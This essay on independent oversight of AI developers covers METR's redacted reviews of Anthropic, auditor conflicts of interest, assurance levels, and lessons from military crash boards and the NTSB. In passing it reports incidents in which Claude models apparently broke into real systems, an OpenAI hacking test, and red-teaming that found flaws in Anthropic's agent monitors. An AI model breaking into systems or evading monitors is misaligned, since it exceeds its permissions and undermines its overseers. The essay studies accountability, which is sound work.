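The first piece, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), disclosed that it was written under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review or cut any part of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) both came out on 5 November. Anthropic could still redact non-public information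 from these two but could not veto them. METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the missing material.

| METR's work | What METR saw | Anthropic's power | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto and redaction | No cuts; minor changes after Anthropic's comments |
| Automated R&D review, 5 November | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Redaction only | METR described every cut that was important to its conclusions |
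| R&D acceleration assessment, 5 November | About 11 weeks of internal data, and staff interviews | Redaction only | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic cut nothing from METR's earlier review, when it had the most power over the text, but cut heavily in November, after giving up some of that power. This is probably because METR had much more to reveal by then. A short review of one document contains few secrets, whereas an evaluator who spends 11 weeks with internal data will base its conclusions on information that competitors would want. Deeper access can therefore make the published conclusion better informed while leaving the public with less of the evidence for it.

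Giving up the veto was still an improvement. A company has no reason to veto a review it finds acceptable, so publication of the October review does not show that Anthropic would have allowed a harsh one. Readers also can't know how many reviews a veto has blocked.

According to the November assessment, Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and much of the speedup probably came from AI assistance (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic said its cuts were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". There is a good safety reason to withhold such information, and a strong commercial one too.

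METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some of the cuts hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. It also said that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. This ambiguity makes the cuts more damaging, because readers have to trust METR's judgment in weighing the evidence as well as its honesty in reporting it, and no other researcher can repeat the analysis.

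Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued against this kind of reliance in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She accepted that readers must trust evaluators not to lie, but wanted readers to see enough evidence to make the difficult judgments themselves. Open evidence would also let outsiders judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one. She thought the Hugging Face report had come fairly close to this ideal, although it left out the team's prompts and code. The November assessment was much further from it. Cotra had acknowledged that redactions would be an obstacle, and METR could not have published the removed evidence without breaking its agreement.

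Publishing the main finding may also have done Anthropic little harm. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors would find "twice as fast" attractive, even though it is a warning to people worried about losing control of AI.

The companion review is better evidence that METR could say things unwelcome to Anthropic. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, noted a difference between the two versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from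 one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

The numerical difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but "not yet" sounds much more reassuring than "possibly already". The public learned of the change because someone outside Anthropic had read both versions and was free to compare them.

### METR's inquiry into the Anthropic break-ins

METR has a separate agreement with Anthropic to investigate the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. Anthropic announced it on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), where it also withdrew its July explanation. The agreement gives METR access to Anthropic's staff and eight weeks, which may be extended. The original plan at OpenAI was for two days.

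Outside investigators could test Anthropic's newer explanation, which rests largely on experiments that Anthropic designed, ran and mostly graded with its own models. They might restart Claude Mythos 5 from different points in the transcripts, or have people grade a sample of the results. Unlike the main model in the OpenAI inquiry, Mythos 5 was still available for testing when Anthropic ran its experiments.

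Eight weeks from the announcement would have ended in early November. METR listed no report on the Anthropic incidents among its updates up to 23 November, although that list omits some of its reports, including the one on OpenAI. Its home page featured the OpenAI inquiry and the November assessment, but no report on the Anthropic incidents. The Anthropic inquiry may have needed its extension, or METR and Anthropic may have been negotiating over cuts. METR was also busy with the R&D assessment at Anthropic until late October. Until a report appears, readers have no similarly detailed account to compare with Anthropic's.

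### The case that METR is no real check

The plan to embed evaluators had critics before it began. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered with a flat no and particularly scorned Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

Gyges objects mainly to personal ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. There is some precedent in a 2016 case, in which the accounting firm Ernst & Young agreed to pay $9.3 million after the Securities and Exchange Commission found that one of its partners had become too close a friend of a client's finance chief, and that another was romantically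 involved with a client's chief accounting officer.

The objection about money is weaker. Gyges correctly points out that free tokens are worth cash, and also traces some of METR's funding to people with ties to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main backers have invested in Anthropic, funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that programme gave METR $10 million. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR but admits having no proof. The sum is also small beside the $71 million that METR raised in half a year, and none of these connections suggests that a funder tried to influence a report.

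METR is small. Gyges put its staff at about 35, compared with thousands at Anthropic. By late November, METR listed 27 technical staff, who had several companies to cover.

The last objection, that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, may be the most important, though Gyges treats it as the least. Friendship can bias what an evaluator writes, but critics can at least compare the report with whatever evidence is public. A company that can end the evaluator's access can prevent a report altogether. A bank can't ask its supervisor to leave, so Amodei's comparison with bank supervision fails on the point that would have been most reassuring.

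METR's record is the best evidence against the claim that it is captive. In May 2026, it publicly concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). It criticised the size, questions and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. Two months earlier, a METR employee had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic responded by giving METR desks and much more access. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would not have written the May review. But it is easier for a company to hear that its argument is weak than that its product is dangerous, so this record does not fully test METR's willingness to criticise or Anthropic's willingness to accept criticism.

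Expertise is also scarce. Ryan Greenblatt, who had joined the OpenAI inquiry from Redwood Research, appeared on METR's staff list three months later. Many of the people who understand frontier models well have worked at a frontier developer or have friends at one. A rule that excluded all of them would leave investigators who, like the panel of judges in the Larkfield example, were unsure what to ask even though they could ask anything.

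Defenders of the arrangement can add that disclosed limits are better than hidden ones, since readers of the November assessment know that most of the best evidence is missing. But disclosure does less than people expect. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, tested it by having volunteers guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar close up. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to compensate. METR, unlike an anonymous adviser in a laboratory, has a reputation to protect, but its readers are no better than the volunteers at knowing how much to discount what it reports.

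Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. This would cost little, and METR would not need any company's permission.

### Rules for people who audit

Evaluators have begun to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, produced a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independent work. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found the 19-page standard full of gaps. For example, evaluators must disclose whether anyone on the team currently works for the company being evaluated, but not whether anyone used to work there or is about to.

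During the R&D assessment at Anthropic, one of the evaluators was discussing a job with the company, but the correct answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still "No". METR disclosed the talks anyway, and Bak-Coleman found them on its disclosure page. Bak-Coleman also noted that METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed OpenAI among others, credits a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to METR, and that the report's checklist does not mention the earlier job. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks its authors about the previous four years.

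US financial auditors would have handled both cases differently. An audit team member who starts talking to the client about a job must report it and leave the audit. Someone who joins the audit firm from the client can't help audit the accounts for the period when they worked for the client.

These rules for auditors are strict partly because the client still pays. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000, the year before its accounts turned out to be fraudulent. A 2002 law left companies paying for their own audits but had a committee of independent directors choose the auditor. It also barred auditors from selling many other services to the same client, made the lead partner leave a client's audit after five years, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms.

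METR is stricter about fees than any accounting firm but has much less protection in other respects. A listed US company that dismisses its auditor must announce it within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements. The auditor then writes a public letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account. A developer that agreed to the same rules for its embedded evaluators could still remove them, but it would have to do so publicly.

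An assessor's ties to a developer's competitor create a conflict of interest that accountants seldom have to consider. In November 2026, OpenAI announced Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. Bak-Coleman observes that under AEF-1 Goodfire would have to disclose that stake if Anthropic still holds it, but could continue as an assessor. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let experts with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected. AI evaluators could adopt a similar rule, letting people with close ties to a developer or its competitor explain the evidence to colleagues, who then decide what it means.

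### Four levels of assurance

An evaluator with no ties to a company might still be unable to tell whether the company had shown it everything. To address this, Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 that AI audits be graded on four AI Assurance Levels. At the first level, which they consider the best of existing practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, auditors see more non-public information, take less of it on trust and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and considers the third and fourth not yet feasible.

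On this scale, the OpenAI inquiry is probably near the bottom, since it covered one episode and relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted. METR's team inside Anthropic may be approaching the second level. It is still far from the fourth, because six people with employee-like access can't be sure that nobody has withheld anything from them, any more than ordinary employees can.

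The proposal also includes safeguards for auditors' independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between industry and auditing, in either direction, would have to wait before starting the new role. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit modelled on the accounting oversight board would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Three of the paper's many co-authors work at METR, which would be subject to these rules and might also gain customers because of them.

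Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The most thorough approach would be to pay evaluators from a common fund and assign them at random, as in Gujarat. But there are so few qualified evaluators that the one chosen would often have recently worked with the company or its main competitor. The company could also still refuse to let the evaluator in, unless the law required it to give access.

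## Separating causes from blame: military investigation boards

An outside investigator with full access to an AI company still depends on engineers being willing to admit mistakes. The US Air Force has the same problem with pilots and mechanics, so it investigates most serious crashes twice. One investigation is meant to prevent future crashes and keeps witnesses' admissions secret. The other gathers evidence that courts, disciplinary hearings and bereaved families can use, and publishes its report.

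### Two boards for one crash

Both inquiries normally follow a "Class A" accident, meaning a death, a permanent total disability, a destroyed aircraft or at least $2.5 million of damage. The safety investigation board goes first. Air Combat Command's *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations* (2025) describes the process in a command with about 1,050 aircraft. The command's flight safety office picks the board's members, who work under a senior officer and have roughly thirty days. They spend the first week or so at the crash site and with witnesses, then two weeks on findings and recommendations, which they present to the commander who convened them. They can give their best professional judgement without meeting a heavy burden of proof, so the Air Force can quickly check the rest of its fleet for the same fault.

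The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021) lets the safety board promise witnesses confidentiality only in certain kinds of investigation, such as those into aviation and space accidents, and only if the witness seems reluctant to talk. The Air Force may not then use the statement to punish the witness, block a promotion or decide who pays for the damage. A witness who lies loses the protection for the whole statement. The board can make the same promise to the companies that built the aircraft, but privileged material may not go to their lawyers or public relations staff.

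The accident investigation board starts work once the safety board has finished. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aerospace and Ground Accident Investigations* (2019), the senior commander who convened the safety board also convenes and funds the accident board. The accident board's president must come from outside the wing that had the accident and, if anybody died, must be a general or about to become one. The board interviews witnesses again without promising confidentiality. Its president then gives an opinion on what probably caused the accident, briefs the families and signs a report that the Air Force puts on a public website.

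The safety board gives the accident board all its factual material, such as wreckage analysis and maintenance records, but withholds the confidential statements and its own deliberations, findings and recommendations. Nobody can sit on both boards, and an accident investigator who sees privileged material generally has to leave. The commander must also convene the accident board before hearing the safety board's results, so those results can't influence the choice of its president.

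This separation makes the promise believable. If a pilot told the safety board in confidence that she had skipped a checklist, and the accident board then asked about it, the next pilot would keep quiet. The drawback is that the Air Force may know more about a crash than it tells the public. The accident board could even publish an opinion that the safety investigators know to be incomplete.

### Why courts protect the statements

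Jack Machin was the only survivor when a B-25 bomber crashed after taking off from Denver in 1956. He sued the maker of its propeller assemblies and demanded the Air Force's investigation report. The Air Force replied that its investigators could not compel testimony and had to rely on promises of confidentiality, and that a manufacturer's experts would be unlikely to blame their own company if someone could use their reports to sue it.

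In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), the D.C. Circuit held that safety privilege covered confidential statements, conclusions based on them, and the Air Force's deliberations and policy recommendations. The privilege did not cover what Air Force mechanics had found in the wreckage, because they would have reported the same things anyway. The Air Force then offered the mechanics' reports with their opinions removed. The court rejected this offer and ruled that a judge, not the Secretary of the Air Force, should decide which passages were privileged.

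An older case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), shows why it matters who decides whether a report can be withheld. According to FindLaw's summary, widows of civilians killed on a military test flight asked for the crash report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it without any judge reading it, because the government said it contained military secrets. That is a different and stronger privilege. Decades later, after the Air Force had declassified the report, relatives found little in it about the secret equipment on board, but they learned that the aircraft lacked heat shields that Air Force orders required.

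The safety privilege reached the Supreme Court in 1984. Captain Richard Hoover had sued the makers of his ejection equipment after an engine failure, and they wanted the confidential statements that he and an airman had given. *Machin* prevented them from getting the statements through the lawsuit, so they requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. The Court unanimously refused to let them use the Act to get around the privilege. It assumed that the privilege was valid without deciding the point, because nobody had properly challenged it.

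At oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corporation* (1984), Samuel Alito, then the government's lawyer, argued that confidentiality gets witnesses to say more. Witnesses generally speak to both the safety investigators and the accident board, so he called the accident board "a sort of control group". He said safety investigators had compared the two sets of statements in hundreds of cases, and the confidential ones frequently held valuable information that the accident board never heard. When Justice Rehnquist found it odd that people would say more when they were not under oath, Alito answered that this was human nature.

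Alito's claim is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. The safety board always interviews witnesses first, when their memories are fresh. The people who compared the statements belonged to the organisation that wanted to keep the privilege. A witness who has already told everything in confidence may also feel less need to repeat it in public, so the privilege may improve the first statement partly at the expense of the second. Alito gave no figures for the size of the effect.

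### When the commander owns the inquiry

The US Army also runs separate safety investigations after accidents. For most other matters, from lost equipment to civilian deaths, a commander can order an inquiry under Army Regulation 15-6. The commander appoints an officer in writing and sets the questions. The officer interviews witnesses, collects documents and reports what the greater weight of the evidence supports. A military lawyer reviews the report, and the commander can then approve the findings, reject them or substitute others.

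| | Safety board | Accident board | AR 15-6 inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Preventing another accident | Evidence for claims, discipline and the public | Whatever facts the commander asks for |
| Confidentiality | For reluctant witnesses | None | None |
| Commander's power over the conclusions | Can accept them or order more work | Can return the report, but may not dictate the opinion | Can change or reject them |
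| Publication | Factual part only | Yes | If the military chooses |

An AR 15-6 inquiry is quick and flexible, and it suits a commander who doesn't know what happened. It works much less well when the commander's own orders may be among the causes.

The Air Force has a milder form of the same weakness. A commander who convenes both boards may also have set the training and maintenance priorities that contributed to the crash. Air Force rules forbid undue influence on the accident board, but they allow the commander to suggest alternative explanations to its president. Comments on the draft from the commander's staff are not attached to the published report.

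A 2010 Osprey crash in Afghanistan that killed four people tested these rules. The accident board's president, Brigadier General Donald Harvel, thought that a loss of engine power had probably contributed. The general who had convened the board attached a statement disagreeing. Harvel later said that superiors had pressed him to change his opinion. He kept it and the Air Force published it, so the protection worked, but it depended on his stubbornness, and an officer hoping for another promotion might have given way.

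According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Flying Safety*, a panel that reviewed the Air Force's safety work rejected proposals for a fully independent investigator modelled on the NTSB. Still, commanders have given up more control over investigations than most AI developers have. They generally can't decline to investigate a Class A crash, and they can't withhold the accident board's report.

### Kabul and Minab

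These rules apply to accidents. The Air Force exempts enemy action and suspected friendly fire from accident boards. When a US strike kills civilians, the military usually relies on inquiries ordered by commanders or political leaders, with no guarantee of a public report.

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a car in Kabul. The military said it had stopped an imminent attack by the Islamic State. Three days later, General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, called the strike "righteous". On 10 September, The New York Times published security-camera footage and interviews showing that the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group and had apparently been loading water containers. A week later, the general in charge of US forces in the region conceded that the strike was a mistake and had killed ten civilians,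 seven of them children.

The military had its own inquiry under way and might have corrected itself eventually. Records of that inquiry, which The New York Times later sued to obtain, showed that analysts had concluded within about three hours that the strike had killed children. The chain of command had the most important fact on the first day, but the military publicly defended the strike for more than two weeks.

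The defence secretary then ordered a review by the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said. Said had played no part in the strike, but he was a serving officer who reported to the leaders of his own service. He found that the strike team had interpreted what it saw to fit what it expected, and that communication had broken down. Video showed a child near the car two minutes before the launch, but he thought the team could easily have missed this in real time. He called the strike an honest mistake that broke no law, and left discipline to commanders. In December 2021 the Pentagon announced it would punish nobody.

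Said may have been right, and he sensibly recommended having someone in the room whose job is to question the team's assumptions. But his full report stayed classified, so outsiders could not check his conclusion against the evidence. The same institution had also carried out the strike, investigated it and decided what should follow.

The next case involved AI more directly. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Iranian officials put the dead at more than 175. A UN mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). US forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps officers find and choose targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it helped them hit more than 1,000 targets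 in 24 hours.

*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that by 5 March an initial military investigation had found that US forces were probably responsible for the school strike. Investigators in a fuller inquiry then interviewed service members involved in the strike. In June, while that inquiry was still going on, President Trump said, "I don't think it was us." An investigating officer who concludes otherwise has to contradict the commander-in-chief. The Air Force bans undue influence on its accident boards to keep them out of this position.

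In July, more than two dozen senators asked for an unclassified account within a week, and the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the document had been nearly finished for months but the defence secretary's advisers were holding it until after the elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, 271 days after the strike. Under the Air Force's limit for accidents of high public interest, the families would have been due a briefing within about 180 days.

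The public therefore knows the findings only through leaks. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that the review blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Former officials told O'Connor that such systems had largely worked as programmed, and that their users may have been unable to keep up. These accounts could all be true, but they call for different remedies, and whoever leaks a summary can choose which cause to put first. Other users of AI targeting software can't learn much from a headline that blames the AI.

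### How the Columbia board became independent

An inquiry can become independent even if the organisation it examines controls it at first. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven crew members. NASA's administrator set up an investigation board the same day, using a plan prepared in the years after the Challenger disaster. The plan assigned most of the seats to safety officials from the armed forces and other federal agencies. Harold Gehman, a retired admiral, led the board.

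The quick start helped investigators recover the debris, but under its charter the board reported to NASA's administrator and relied on NASA staff. Members of Congress objected within two weeks. NASA revised the charter, and Gehman obtained a separate budget and hired his own staff. The board also added five members from outside, including a Nobel-winning physicist and Sally Ride, a former astronaut who had helped investigate the Challenger disaster. At Gehman's request, NASA took managers who had made decisions about Columbia's flight off the teams supporting the inquiry.

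The board was never completely separate from NASA. About 400 NASA engineers worked alongside its staff of more than 120, and NASA paid the new outside members. The changes affected who could set the questions and approve the answers. The board also adopted the military's practice of promising confidentiality in interviews, but it published its findings in full.

The physical cause was a piece of insulating foam that broke off the fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. During re-entry, hot gas entered the wing through the damage. NASA's shuttle manager had doubted in the first week that foam could do this. The board had engineers fire a similar piece at a wing panel, and the foam tore a hole about 40 centimetres wide.

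The board concluded that NASA's organisation contributed to the accident as much as the foam did. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without disaster, so managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers tried three times during the flight to get images of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. One engineer drafted an email calling that decision close to irresponsible, but never sent it. NASA was also under pressure to finish part of the space station by February 2004, and the safety staff relied on funding from the programme they were supposed to check. The board recommended a technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for schedules.

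A board that answered to NASA's administrator probably would not have written all of this, because he had backed the 2004 deadline. Congress could press for the changes because it controls NASA's budget. No one had comparable power over OpenAI when it set the terms for METR, and the scope of METR's questions never widened.

### A safety privilege for AI developers

Other developers would benefit from hearing why OpenAI's on-call staff thought the hacking test could continue on 27 June. But the staff have good reasons to keep quiet, and attorney-client privilege would protect the company rather than them. A safety privilege like the Air Force's protects witnesses from their employer as well as from outsiders.

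A promise not to punish witnesses would probably make some AI engineers more open, though the effect may be smaller than in the Air Force. A skilled AI researcher can often find another job, while a pilot can lose a career over one admission. Many AI engineers also own shares in their employer, and the promise would not protect them from losing money if their evidence hurt the company.

A developer can't create this protection by itself, because even if it promises not to dismiss anyone, a court can still demand the interview notes. In the Air Force, a service member who misuses privileged statements commits a military offence. An AI engineer would need similar assurance from a statute.

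Companies would be tempted to use such a law to hide evidence. Congress gave American hospitals a version of it in 2005, protecting the material they prepare for outside patient-safety organisations. A Florida hospital later refused to give a patient's family certain incident reports because it had placed them in its protected system. In 2017 the state's supreme court ruled against the hospital, since Florida law required it to keep those records anyway.

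*Machin* suggests that, for AI, the privilege should cover only what people tell safety investigators after an incident, with a judge settling disputes. It should not cover transcripts, security alerts, training records or internal messages written at the time, which, like wreckage, exist whether or not anyone promises confidentiality. Nor should it cover the results of rerunning a model, which resemble the mechanics' reports. The privilege would then let a company hide little that it could not already hide by never holding the interviews.

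The argument for two tracks is that engineers can speak freely to the safety investigators while victims still get usable evidence from the other track. A regulator or claimant can build a case from the records and fresh interviews, and the safety investigators don't have to wait for that case to finish. However, two tracks cost more, and witnesses have to give their accounts twice. Finding two sets of competent investigators is also a serious obstacle, because the field struggles to supply even one.

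The strongest objection is that secrecy reduces public trust, which AI developers already lack. Readers already have to trust METR's account of evidence that Anthropic removed. Privileged interviews would add more evidence that readers can't check, and the law would protect its secrecy. Developers might also find it harder to share lessons anonymously. The Air Force removes dates, places and names from safety reports before circulating them more widely, but it concedes that some accidents are too well known for this to work. There are so few frontier developers that this would be true of almost any serious AI incident.

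The Columbia board handled confidentiality better than the Air Force does. The Air Force keeps its safety board's findings and recommendations secret along with witness statements. The Columbia board protected what individuals had told it but published its conclusions and most of the evidence behind them. The NTSB publishes its conclusions too, and the law keeps them out of lawsuits. An AI inquiry could withhold an engineer's words and still tell the public that staff had seen a warning and misjudged it.

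Developers should also be wary of copying the Air Force's practice of having both boards answer to the same commander. The Air Force can partly justify this because its rules, not the commander, determine when a serious crash needs an accident board and require that board to publish. A developer that ran both investigations under its own policy could learn everything from the confidential one, then decide how much information to give the public one.

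## Separating the investigator from the regulator: the NTSB and the FAA

The Air Force's two boards answer to the same commander. American civil aviation had a similar weakness, because the officials who regulated flying also investigated crashes. Congress took almost fifty years to separate the two jobs completely.

A regulator that investigates an accident often has to judge its own decisions. It employs people who know the aircraft, and it can ground a whole fleet the same day, but it has usually approved the design of the part that broke and written the rules on how often mechanics had to inspect it. The FAA also employs air traffic controllers, so after a collision it may have to judge its own staff. It is easier for an FAA official to blame the pilot than to find that the agency should never have certified the aircraft, because the official would have to explain the second finding to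 colleagues and eventually to the victims' lawyers.

This can bias an inquiry even when everyone involved is honest. Engineers who decided that a latch was safe have already heard the arguments against it and rejected them, so they will tend to look first for a mechanic who closed it badly.

### From the Commerce Department to a separate board

The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Department of Commerce responsible for investigating aircraft accidents. The same department licensed pilots, approved aircraft and was supposed to help the young industry grow. In 1935 an airliner crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting. The department faulted the airline, but a Senate committee pointed to failings in the department's own navigation aids.

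Democracy Forward's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025), a court brief for a board member whom the president dismissed, traces what Congress did next. The brief argues one side of a case, but it quotes the statutes at length. In 1938 Congress created an Air Safety Board inside a new aviation authority and told the board to work independently of that authority. Two years later President Roosevelt merged the board into the Civil Aeronautics Board, which wrote safety rules until 1958 and investigated accidents that happened under them.

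The NTSB opened in April 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. Its members could reach their own conclusions, and the president could remove them only for cause, but they relied on the department for administrative support. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 removed the NTSB from the department, effective April 1975.

Congress explained in the act that the board had to investigate accidents in industries that other agencies regulated, continually review those agencies' rules, and publish conclusions that might embarrass their officials. It wrote that "No Federal agency can properly perform such functions unless it is totally separate".

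Congress left the power to change safety rules with the Department of Transportation. If the NTSB could impose its own rules, it would soon be investigating accidents that happened under them, which was the problem with the Civil Aeronautics Board.

### The DC-10 cargo door

The rear cargo door of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10, a wide-body airliner, opened outwards, so the air pressure inside the aircraft pushed against the latches. Lock pins were supposed to stop the latches from slipping. According to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*, a cargo hatch blew off during certification tests in 1970, and the FAA ordered a correction.

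On 12 June 1972, a ramp worker in Detroit could not close the handle on a DC-10's rear door, so he pushed it with his knee. This left a small vent in the door crooked. He showed it to a mechanic, who let the aircraft leave. The NTSB's *American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA, Near Windsor, Ontario, Canada* (1973) describes how the door tore off at about 11,750 feet. Air rushed out of the hold, and the pressure in the cabin above pushed part of the floor down. The control cables ran through the floor beams, so the pilots lost the rudder and most of their pitch control. They landed the aircraft, and eleven people had minor injuries. No passengers had been sitting on the part of the floor that fell.

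Tests at the manufacturer's plant showed that about 120 pounds of force could close the handle without the lock pins in place. That force also bent a tube inside the door against a switch, which probably explains why the cockpit warning light had stayed off. In *Safety Recommendations A-72-97 & 98* (1972), issued 24 days after the accident, the NTSB asked the FAA to require two changes. The first was a lock that made it physically impossible to close the handle unless the pins had engaged. The second was vents in the cabin floor, so that losing a cargo door for any reason would not make the floor collapse.

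The FAA could have made such changes compulsory through an airworthiness directive, an order that airlines must obey, and its regional office had begun to prepare one. According to Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009), the head of the FAA then personally intervened and reached an understanding with the president of McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division. FAA historians confirm that the agency wrote a directive and never released it. The manufacturer sent airlines service bulletins, which recommended modifications but did not require them. Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery* describes the bulletin as asking for less fundamental changes than the NTSB wanted.

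Both sides had reasons to prefer a quiet solution. McDonnell Douglas was competing with Boeing and Lockheed in a market that many people thought too small for three manufacturers, and a directive would have alerted every buyer to the fault. The FAA had a legal duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it, and Congress did not remove the duty to promote until 1996.

Fifteen days after the Windsor accident, Dan Applegate, an engineer at Convair, the subcontractor that built the DC-10's fuselage, wrote a memo predicting that cargo doors would come open again and that aircraft would be lost. His managers did not pass the warning on to McDonnell Douglas. The public learned of the memo through lawsuits after the next accident, which shows that claimants' lawyers sometimes find evidence that safety investigators miss.

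On 3 March 1974, the rear cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 came off shortly after the aircraft left Paris. The floor collapsed and severed the control cables, and 77 seconds later the aircraft crashed into a forest, killing all 346 people on board. The French commission of inquiry wrote that the risks had been evident since Windsor but "no efficacious corrective action had followed". It recommended that regulators use compulsory directives whenever safety was at serious risk, "whatever the financial repercussions".

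The FAA issued a directive three days after the crash. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974) noted that this was the FAA's first mandatory action on the door and still fell short of what the board had recommended in 1972. The NTSB's staff had looked at several modified aircraft and found the lock pins hard to see through the new inspection window, even with a flashlight. The FAA had amended the directive four times by December 1975, according to its *74-08-04 McDonnell Douglas* (1975).

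It is uncertain whether a directive in 1972 would have saved 346 lives. The Turkish aircraft lacked a support plate that one of the bulletins called for, although McDonnell Douglas's records showed that the company had fitted it. A false record could also have hidden a failure to comply with a directive, unless an inspector had looked inside the door. The floor vents might have made more difference, since they would have protected the control cables even with the door gone.

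The NTSB was still inside the Department of Transportation in 1972, but it diagnosed the fault quickly and correctly. Some of the FAA's own engineers evidently thought the door needed a compulsory fix too, since they had started to draft one, but the FAA could shelve that draft in private. The NTSB could only recommend a fix, not require it, but it published its recommendations, so after the Paris crash anyone could check what the FAA had known and when.

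The FAA remained slow to act even after full separation. In February 1989 a cargo door opened on a United Airlines Boeing 747 near Hawaii, and nine people died. According to the FAA's *Boeing 747-122*, the NTSB cited Boeing and the FAA for failing to act in time after an earlier incident with the same kind of door.

### How an NTSB investigation works

The law makes the NTSB responsible for investigating civil aviation accidents and major rail, road, pipeline and marine accidents. An airline has to report an accident immediately, and neither the airline nor the FAA can decline an investigation. For a major crash, the NTSB sends a "go team" of specialists in subjects such as engines, structures and human performance. An investigator-in-charge runs the investigation, and a board member usually travels with the team to brief the press.

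The airline has to preserve the wreckage and its own records until the NTSB takes custody of them. The flight recorders go to the NTSB's own laboratory. The NTSB's investigation takes priority over those of other federal agencies, but the NTSB must hand the lead to the FBI if the attorney general determines that the crash was probably a crime.

The NTSB can issue subpoenas, and the attorney general can ask a court to enforce them. When Democracy Forward searched for civil cases under the enforcement provisions, it found only two, from 1989 and 2009, and only the 1989 case concerned a subpoena. Companies evidently comply most of the time without being taken to court. An airline or manufacturer that refused would also still have to deal with the FAA, which can take away its licence to operate.

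Investigators then write up the facts and put them in a public docket, which usually includes interview transcripts, test results and photographs. The NTSB normally opens the docket before it reaches its conclusions, so outsiders can check the reasoning against the evidence. Readers of METR's November assessment could not do this because of Anthropic's cuts.

The staff draft a report, and for a major accident the board members debate it at a public meeting. They vote on the findings, the recommendations and the probable cause, which is the board's short statement of why the accident happened. A member who disagrees can publish a separate statement.

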